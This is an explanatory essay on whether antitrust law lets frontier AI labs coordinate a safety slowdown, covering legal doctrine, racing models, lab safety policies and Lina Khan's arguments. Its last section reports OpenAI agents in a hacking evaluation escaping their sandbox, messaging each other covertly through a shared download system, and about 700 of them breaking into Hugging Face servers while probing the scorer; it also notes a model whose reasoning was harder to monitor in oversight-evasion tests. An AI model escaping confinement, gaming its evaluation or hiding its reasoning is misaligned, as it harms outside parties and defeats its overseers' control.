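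Suppose three labs each plan to release a better model in March. One discovers a trick that makes its model give instructions for a biological weapon, and warns the other two. All three can fix the flaw and still compete for customers in March. If they also agree to wait until September, customers lose six months of better products, and no lab has to fear that a rival will release first. The delay may be wise, but the agreement removes the competitive pressure that antitrust law is meant to protect.

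In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court could treat an agreed pause as an output restriction and declare it illegal per se. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said it ordinarily condemns output limits that way. The Court made an exception for the colleges' limits on televised football, because college sports cannot exist unless teams agree on some rules. It examined the limits under the rule of reason instead, and still struck them down. AI labs would find it hard to claim the same exception, because each can build a model without the others.

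Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association said its ban on competitive bidding prevented dangerously poor work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and the engineers could not ask judges to exempt their industry from that decision.

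Felstead sees some room for a different result. An AI disaster would mostly hurt people who had neither bought nor sold the model, so a court might view a pause with outside monitoring more favorably. But the engineers lost even though they also said they were protecting the public.

He examines a scheme from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how much depends on the design. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models. They resume when the danger is under control. The table compares versions of the scheme with other kinds of cooperation.

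| Arrangement | Do labs agree to limit their products? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| One lab delays its own model | No | Low |
| Labs warn each other of a flaw or an attack | No | Low |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Indirectly | Uncertain |
| Labs promise each other to pause after a failed test | Yes | High, possibly illegal per se |
| A statute orders all labs to stop at a set point | No, they obey a law | Very low |

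To make a pause credible, labs would want written promises, ways to check on each other and penalties for cheating. The same terms would make it easier for a plaintiff to prove an illegal agreement.

### What the labs may already do together

The FTC and the Justice Department dealt with a similar question in 2014, when companies worried that sharing information about hackers might break antitrust law. The agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to cause problems. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covered information such as defensive measures and the signatures of known attacks, but not prices, output, customers or strategic plans.

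A year later Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted private exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law, with an expiry date. The act did not permit competitors to exchange information about their future competitive planning. Supporters of a waiver can cite the act as a case of Congress exempting safety cooperation, while opponents can point out that it left out the kind of information labs would exchange to coordinate their pace.

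Labs can also use the Justice Department's business review procedure to describe a particular plan and ask whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable opinion does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, although a court may find it persuasive.

The third source of protection is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, anyone who wins a case against them can recover only the actual loss and costs, rather than three times the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic could rely on the act to develop a better test for dangerous capabilities together.

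They could not easily use it for a slowdown. The act generally does not protect agreements that restrict a partner's research outside the venture, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information. A pacing agreement consists largely of such restrictions. Holland & Knight therefore describes the act's protection as partial and thinks a pacing agreement may need help from the government or a new law.

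Miller, an antitrust lawyer, concludes that existing routes allow more collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests. That seems right for joint testing and for warnings about flaws, incidents or misuse. But release dates, training budgets and capability limits are much closer to the decisions competitors must make separately.

### The anti-monopoly objections

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, based his objection on this distinction. He said in September 2026 that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. He also said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. Lina Khan likewise argued that existing laws cover dangerous products.

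Kanter and Felstead agree on much of the law. Both accept that labs can share information about threats, and both see danger in a joint limit on development. Felstead takes that danger as a reason to create a narrow legal route for such a limit, while Kanter thinks the law is working as it should. Their main disagreement is over whether a single lab can remain careful while its rivals press ahead.

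Hanley and Rao (2026) rejected the request as "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also proposed a structure for supervised safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Daniel Hanley co-wrote the 2024 roadmap from the Open Markets Institute and Mozilla, so their proposal is good evidence that at least some of the school's members accept talks among the largest labs under the right conditions.

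Supervised talks have an advantage over an exemption. If an official is in the room, the labs will find it harder to move from discussing a dangerous flaw to discussing when each will release its next model. But supervision does not by itself protect the labs from private lawsuits. How well it works also depends on the supervisor, and Hanley and Rao evidently had little faith in the government at the time.

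The school doesn't object to all cooperation among competitors. Brandeis dissented in 1921 when the Supreme Court condemned hardwood producers for exchanging information on prices and production. He thought such exchanges could help small firms survive beside large ones. In January 2025 Khan's FTC issued a policy statement on the antitrust exemption for workers who organise, which Mondaq compares with the labs' request. Someone who wants to disperse power can consistently support that exemption and oppose one for AI labs, because workers who organise usually face a stronger employer.

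Some existing cooperation in the name of security shows why the school is wary. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) describes a partnership among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies from replicating their models. The partnership may serve national security, but it also protects the three companies from cheaper competitors. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses the company's Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, gives members exclusive access to a preview of the model. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, an analysis in *ProMarket* argued that this arrangement could violate Section 1. There is good reason to keep a powerful hacking tool from the public, but that reason doesn't determine which companies should have access.

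### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Critics outside the neo-Brandeisian school also suspected Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Il Foglio called the plan "a sort of cartel" and noted that Anthropic was asking governments to make its rivals accept the same evaluators it had accepted. Andrew Ferguson, Trump's FTC chairman, told an audience in Washington, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging".

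How much a slowdown would help the leader depends on what the labs agree to limit. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a smaller lab. If both must develop at half speed, the smaller lab will need a year to reach Anthropic's present level. If no lab may exceed a fixed level of capability until its model passes certain tests, the smaller lab can catch up while Anthropic waits. The checkpoints Holland & Knight describes are closer to the second design, so they would protect the leader less. The leading labs would still have a large say in the tests, which is also a problem with licensing.

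A voluntary agreement also leaves outsiders free to overtake the members. Ordinary cartels share this weakness and last longer when a law keeps newcomers out. Ferguson's remark is strongest on this point because he was objecting to an exemption combined with regulation. Yet a sincere supporter of pacing would want the same combination, because a slowdown that half the industry ignores would achieve little. It is therefore hard to tell from the proposal alone whether its supporters sincerely want pacing or want to keep out competitors.

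A separate problem is the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative objects that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The Accenture payment is the more serious concern, because a firm with that much at stake has a reason not to offend its client. Auditors under the FRONTIER Act would also have a reason not to offend their clients.

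### The case for a waiver

Supporters of a waiver can argue that legal doubt is enough to prevent safety cooperation, without having to show that the cooperation is illegal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, made this argument before Amodei's essay and applied it to joint testing, shared information and pooled resources as well as pauses. A lab's chief lawyer may advise against a lawful plan because defending it could take years. Plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, other customers may sue after the first case, and state attorneys general can act even if the federal government does not.

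Kanter's division and Khan's FTC added to the doubt in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, by withdrawing the federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines had described some arrangements the agencies would normally leave alone. Ferguson said the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". His FTC and the Justice Department began an inquiry into replacement guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May, but AI Central found no replacement that summer.

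The old guidelines would have helped with joint research more than with a slowdown, since they also treated plain agreements to cut output as illegal per se. A new version might not cover the largest labs. The International Center for Law and Economics suggested protecting research collaborations with up to 25% of a market, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would very probably exceed that, so clear guidance for them would have to address AI safety directly.

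On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. Cautious lawyers had feared such a lawsuit. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order against the conduct.

The subscribers rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remark about talks as confirmation. Stan notes that the subscribers do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. Using the request against the companies is likely to discourage other labs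 from seeking waivers.

The case has clear weaknesses. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to describe facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by rivals. Endorsing "variations" of a proposal does not amount to accepting its terms, and Lehane mentioned work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not with SpaceXAI. The doctrine that the Supreme Court established in *Noerr* (1961) also allows competitors to lobby together for legislation, even for laws that would hurt their rivals. It probably protects the executives to the extent that they were calling for regulation.

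The subscribers would also have to show how much the slowdown cost them. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a six-month slowdown made the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber would have lost $1 a month, for a total of $60 million over the six months, and triple damages would be $180 million. With 100 million subscribers, they would be $1.8 billion. Any one of the companies could have to pay the full amount.

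Companies of this size could manage these illustrative sums. The sums would deter smaller labs more, which is itself a competition problem, because those labs might stay out of safety work that the largest labs can afford to defend. For the largest labs, the greater risks are probably a court order and years of handing over internal documents.

Whatever its merits, the lawsuit strengthens the argument that legal doubt is real. It also shows a gap in the solution most enforcers prefer: labs can learn from guidance or a business review letter what the government will do, but private subscribers can still sue. Only a statute can reliably stop them. It could grant an exemption or require the slowdown, in which case the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead calls legislation that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution, and he does not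 want a general exemption for AI labs.

### From the defence bill to December 2026

Some senators had tried to change the law before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. The Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff were behind the effort. Congress passes a version of the bill every year, which makes it a useful way to enact small provisions. But on 3 December lawmakers were still considering what to include, according to The Washington Sun, so the exemption had not become law through the bill.

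The wider request met resistance in Washington. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was somewhat more open. On 17 September he said that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI threats. He added that any frontier lab could have a meeting if it wanted one, but that none had asked.

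In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts with a range of political views about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many of them wanted guidance. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could handle the problem under existing law. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

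Another respondent raised a problem with relying on existing law. If agencies accept that safety can justify less competition, they have to weigh lives and security against prices and innovation, which is outside their expertise and may conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision. They might then have to accept other social goals as justifications too. This objection is especially relevant to the anti-monopoly school, which wants antitrust to serve more than low prices but does not want companies to decide which public purposes excuse a cartel. One expert avoided the problem by calling for regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to be safe. Narechania and Sitaraman also prefer advance rules, though theirs concern market power.

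Anthropic was slow to turn pacing into legislation. The company had shared a draft safety bill with a few congressional offices, and the text leaked. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to put them into policy language.

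Amodei moved further towards legislation at the end of November. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises his second essay, he set out five principles for a law. Labs would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or organisations they license would test the model. The government could block training as well as release. Amodei also wanted a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to keep people involved in AI development.

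A legal speed limit would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because labs would not have to agree on a pace among themselves. It would also settle, at least formally, Karpf's question about who should set the pace. But the arguments about licensing would then apply again, since the government could block training.

The Justice Department published new guidance for companies on 3 December, but on a different subject, corporate use of AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes a nine-page memo in which the department reminds companies of their duties under current law and tells them to maintain strict internal controls. The department also said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI development.

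## The objection that competition makes labs neglect safety

Amodei proposed a joint slowdown on the assumption that rivals would overtake any lab that slowed down much on its own. If he is right, letting more companies compete in AI, as the anti-monopoly school wants, could lead each of them to test less and release sooner. Someone can accept everything the school believes about concentrated power and still conclude that dispersing it would make AI more dangerous.

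### Why a lab that wants to be careful may cut corners

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. Testing a model, studying its effects and delaying its release take time and money. Companies in most industries take such precautions because customers avoid dangerous products, injured people sue and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, developers don't fully understand their own models, and much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product.

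Competition adds to the problem if coming first is worth a lot. A lab that cuts its safety work moves faster and improves its chance of winning, and its rivals fall behind unless they cut theirs too. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. This is a collective-action problem because each lab expects to gain by cutting safety work, even though every lab would be better off if none of them did.

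Some collective-action problems among companies are good for everyone else. In a price war, sellers would all prefer higher prices, but customers benefit, and antitrust law exists partly to protect that kind of competition. Askell and colleagues compare a race in which labs neglect safety to pollution, because both harm outsiders. They also point out that labs could agree to maintain their safety work and still compete on everything else.

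A fine might change a lab's decision to cut corners on safety. Suppose two labs each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 12 and the careful lab earns nothing. Each lab then earns more by cutting corners, whatever the other does. If a regulator fines labs 3 for cutting corners, being careful becomes the better choice for a lab that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. With a fine of 5, being careful is better even if the lab expects its rival to cut corners.

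Trust between labs therefore matters most when penalties are weak. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, which draws on Reuters, reported in September 2026 that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down, but deep distrust between Altman and Amodei stood in the way.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known mathematical version of the argument. It uses five variables to model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

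| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | How much capability matters compared with taking risks |
| s | A team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning, from 0 to 1 |

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

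In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose μ and e both equal 1 and two teams start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to the team, so it gains about 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is 0.005. The team benefits from the cut, and the other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5. At that level the gain and the loss are equal, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

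With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time. The expected loss from a one-point cut in safety falls to 0.002, but the gain stays the same, so the teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2. In general, safety is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

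| Teams | No one knows anyone's capability, e = 1 | No one knows anyone's capability, e = 0.5 | Everyone knows everyone's capability, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for real labs, so these percentages are not forecasts. But Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing the number of teams by encouraging groups to merge, which conflicts directly with the anti-monopoly programme.

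Some of the model's results support the school. Three teams with moderate enmity are safer than two with high enmity. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

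When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With e at 1, a team that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a team 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. One close rival is therefore enough to make the leader choose a low safety level, even if there are few or no other competitors.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The model has a single race with a single prize. Real labs have released one AI system after another, and several earn billions of dollars at once. If the runner-up also does well, losing matters less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Askell and colleagues add that companies which enter a market late often do better than the pioneer, because they can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. Repeated contests also let labs reward a careful rival and retaliate against a careless one. But if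 AI begins to design its own successors, a short lead could become permanent, and the single prize would be a more realistic assumption.

The other assumptions are that a disaster hurts every team equally, that nobody has to pay for causing one and that no regulator sets a minimum standard. The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the case in which no team knows anyone's capability and both μ and e are 1. The last three rows are illustrative extensions of the original model.

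| Assumption | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 80% |
| Other teams get 0.5, not 0, after a rival's disaster | 33% | 53% |
| The team that causes a disaster pays a penalty equal to the prize | 0% | 30% |
| A regulator enforces a safety level of at least 0.9 | 10% | 10% |

Other labs have less reason to fear falling behind if a disaster mainly ruins the lab that caused it. But if the disaster mainly harms the public, labs may take more risk than the model predicts, because they do not account for that harm.

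The liability row is the most useful to the anti-monopoly school because in it, five teams that must pay for their disasters are safer than two that don't have to. Similarly, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that holding cloud providers or model developers liable for how others use their products could force them to screen users. But no company can pay more than it owns, and Askell and colleagues warn that companies may therefore give too little weight to the largest disasters.

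In the last row, the number of teams no longer affects the risk. This holds only if a regulator can measure safety accurately, and tests for dangerous capabilities are still imperfect.

The model understates the risk of a market with many labs because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas every real lab runs powerful models. If each lab had an independent 2% chance of a serious accident each year, the yearly chance of at least one serious accident would be 2% with one lab and 9.6% with five, even if none of them were racing.

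### What labs have changed because of rivals

Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab changing a safety commitment partly because of competition. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

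Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But the policy states that this "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was preparing for a race to the bottom that it did not claim was under way.

Anthropic had other reasons too. It said in February that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the decision but did not seem wrong.

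Under the new policy, some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its rivals do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. Anthropic makes no such promise when a close rival has weak safeguards, even though in the racing model a close rival is what makes a leader take risks. It does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

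OpenAI introduced a similar clause in April 2025, which drew criticism, according to Fortune (2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

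The two policies are good evidence that labs take competitors into account when they write safety rules, but weaker evidence that competition has made any particular model more dangerous. A company may also blame its rivals for a change it wanted to make anyway.

Rivalry has sometimes improved safety practices. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first safety policy in 2023, and that some companies later added filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic found its own filters affordable, which may explain why competition didn't prevent them. It is concerned about later safeguards that would cost far more.

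Labs also slowed down voluntarily in 2026. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic began testing a 14-day waiting period, according to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference fits the collective-action argument, since a lab can accept a short delay alone but wants its rivals to share a long one.

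The market as a whole showed little sign of slowing. In September 2026, the month that the heads of four American labs endorsed a slower pace, ten Chinese companies launched 16 models and the main American labs launched or updated at least 10, according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists further American launches in early October. These launches are evidence that labs are competing for customers, but not that any of them skipped testing.

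### The case for letting labs cooperate

If competition causes the problem, labs might reduce it by working together. Felstead makes this case in a 2025 paper that draws on Askell and colleagues and the racing model. He argues that cooperation would make labs less hostile to each other and give each a stake in the others' safety. A second lab may find a flaw that the developer missed, and a shared incident report can stop others from repeating a mistake. If labs pooled computing power for safety work, smaller developers could run tests they cannot afford now.

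OpenAI and Anthropic tried a form of this in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead considers it a weakness that the tests covered only models already on the market. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, but it could reveal a competitor's plans.

He concedes that most such cooperation may already be lawful, so his proposals mainly aim to remove legal doubt. For information sharing, he supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt exchanges meant to reduce the risks of frontier models. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. For pauses, he suggests amending the existing law on joint research to allow limits on output, provided the limits are triggered by specific safety problems and are transparent, temporary and open to review.

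One of Felstead's examples helps explain why the anti-monopoly school is wary. He imagines labs agreeing not to undercut each other's prices so that they can all afford safety research, and says a court could condemn this as price-fixing even if the labs meant well. The argument for a pause is similar, since it also holds that competition leaves too little time or money for safety and that competitors should therefore agree to compete less. A legal exemption would need to permit a narrow response to a dangerous model without also excusing a price cartel.

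Appeals to conscience have not worked. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In his 2026 article, Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

### The anti-monopoly replies

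Neo-Brandeisians can answer that the race already exists in a concentrated industry led by a handful of companies. In the racing model, the chance of disaster is 50% with only two teams. Mergers would end the race only if they left a single lab. That lab would have less reason to please its customers, and Askell and colleagues accept that a company able to keep out all competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to be careful, though still some.

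Khan's example of Boeing's declining quality is weak evidence about whether competition harms safety, because Boeing still competed with Airbus, and that competition could also have encouraged it to cut costs.

Narechania and Sitaraman add that market structure can worsen harms that people usually blame on a company's conduct, such as bias, inaccuracy and invasions of privacy. They give the example of cancer-detection software that dominates its market because its owner controls the necessary data. The owner could raise the price and spend less on accuracy, since hospitals could not switch to a competitor. Police might likewise have no alternative to a biased facial recognition system if its maker has driven out the competition. During a pandemic, a flaw in the only available diagnostic model could lead to the same wrong treatment everywhere.

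They cite an unpublished paper that finds a causal link between competition and privacy, but they do not claim that competition is sure to fix any of these harms. They present changes to market structure as a complement to direct regulation.

The argument for competition works best when the person choosing a model wants a safe one. A hospital with five models to choose from can pick the most accurate, which helps reduce misdiagnosis. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon will pick the one with the weakest safeguards, so wider choice may also make deliberate misuse easier.

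Buyers can also punish a lab for an unsafe product, but only if they can see the danger. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026. In one test of how the model used a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes was 3.4%, down from 18.8% for an earlier model. But OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. Customers will soon notice an agent that ignores instructions, but few can check whether its reasoning is becoming harder to follow, so competition gives labs a stronger reason to fix the problems that customers notice.

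Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute questions the motives of the labs that call for safety rules. He told Tom's Hardware that many of their views are genuinely held, but that the labs lack "huge moats" and are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A Mozilla report that September put the best freely downloadable models just over four months behind the leading closed ones. Such labs have a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of competition. In the racing model, however, a narrow lead also makes the leader cut corners, so von Thun's observation supports the objection as well as his reply to it.

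The best reply is that binding rules for every company can make competition safer without a private agreement among them. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation, they think, is that regulation, liability and customers together make carelessness expensive. They infer this from comparing industries rather than measuring the effects of competition, but it suggests that an industry can be both competitive and reasonably safe.

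They also compare two industry self-regulation schemes. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice, and experts generally consider it more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful sanctions. If labs set common standards without such a regulator, their scheme would be more like the chemical industry's.

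Anthropic similarly says in its own policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and judge their safety arguments, without burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. This would deal with the collective-action problem without requiring fewer labs, but only among the labs it covered. A purely American rule would not bind the ten Chinese companies that launched models in September, and Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can move to another country more easily than most companies can.

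## Lina Khan's case for existing law, mandatory testing and break-ups

Binding rules for every lab would reduce the pressure to cut corners, and Lina Khan argues that many such rules already exist. Her main example is a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that nobody at OpenAI ordered an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had also left out some of the safeguards used in its public products to see what the models could do.

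OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for downloading software and reach the internet through it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

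The agents first used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, then exploited previously unknown flaws. They ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the hidden strings, but expected the scorer to check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

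The earlier warning signs may matter most to a court. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and another reached the internet two weeks later. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the download system, and security staff rebuilt it without realising how much the agents had been communicating. The tests then resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's staff connected it to their own agents four days later.

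### "No AI exemption"

Khan responded on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his proposal for a slowdown. Common Dreams quotes her as saying there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". She said law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives for creating and releasing "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products".

She had used similar words as FTC chair in April 2024, when, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech's Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024), she listed the laws against collusion, price-fixing, monopolization and fraud. Her 2026 version adds the law on dangerous products, which turns an argument mostly about competition into one about safety. It also slightly overstates the law. No general American law requires a company to vet an AI model before releasing it, so an "unvetted" model is illegal only if the company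 deceives someone, causes harm or breaks a more specific rule.

Khan, who now teaches law at Columbia, made the argument in an essay that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted around the start of October. President Trump had just promised "tremendous self-regulation" after a lunch with AI executives. Khan compared this to Meta's attempts to regulate itself from about 2018, which she thought were meant to head off government scrutiny. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

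She also wrote that Amodei wanted AI companies to police themselves. She left out that he asked governments to require outside evaluators and preferred regulation to an antitrust waiver.

Khan's claim that existing laws are strong enough to deter dangerous behaviour is also in tension with her claims that Trump's executive branch has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests and that judges go easy on corporate lawbreaking. If she is right about both the laws and their enforcement, deterrence would depend heavily on state attorneys general and private lawsuits.

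### Suing over an agent's attack

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can owe compensation for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, applies this law to AI, accusing OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn. Khan notes that several judges have found such cases viable at an early stage, which means the claims could succeed if the plaintiffs later prove their facts.

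Product liability law fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly. Courts generally reserve strict liability for products on the market, and OpenAI had never sold the internal model that drove the attack. The victim would not need to have been a customer to sue, since a pedestrian can sue over a car with defective brakes.

Negligence suits the case better because it concerns conduct. The plaintiff must show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the plaintiff's loss. A common test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose better monitoring costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%, and a break-in costs outsiders $100 million. The monitoring prevents $8 million of expected harm a year, so a company that skips it is careless under this test. OpenAI's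 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* would help a plaintiff because it concludes that the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident.

The plaintiff's loss could be harder to establish. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim. Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses because the agents entered its own computers, but a customer who lost only working time might get nothing.

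Khan also wants enforcers to hold executives accountable. A criminal charge would be difficult on the known facts, because the main federal anti-hacking law punishes intentional access and no human directed the agents. Civil claims are easier to bring. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office is asking the court to hold Altman personally liable.

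Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff in the break-in, but it may never sue. Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company, and Khan pointed out that Nvidia has a "strong incentive to see OpenAI continue full speed ahead". This is the most distinctively anti-monopoly part of her argument, because it means that concentration can stop people from using a law that plainly applies to them. Her point is still a prediction about Nvidia's motives, and public enforcers can act without Nvidia's permission.

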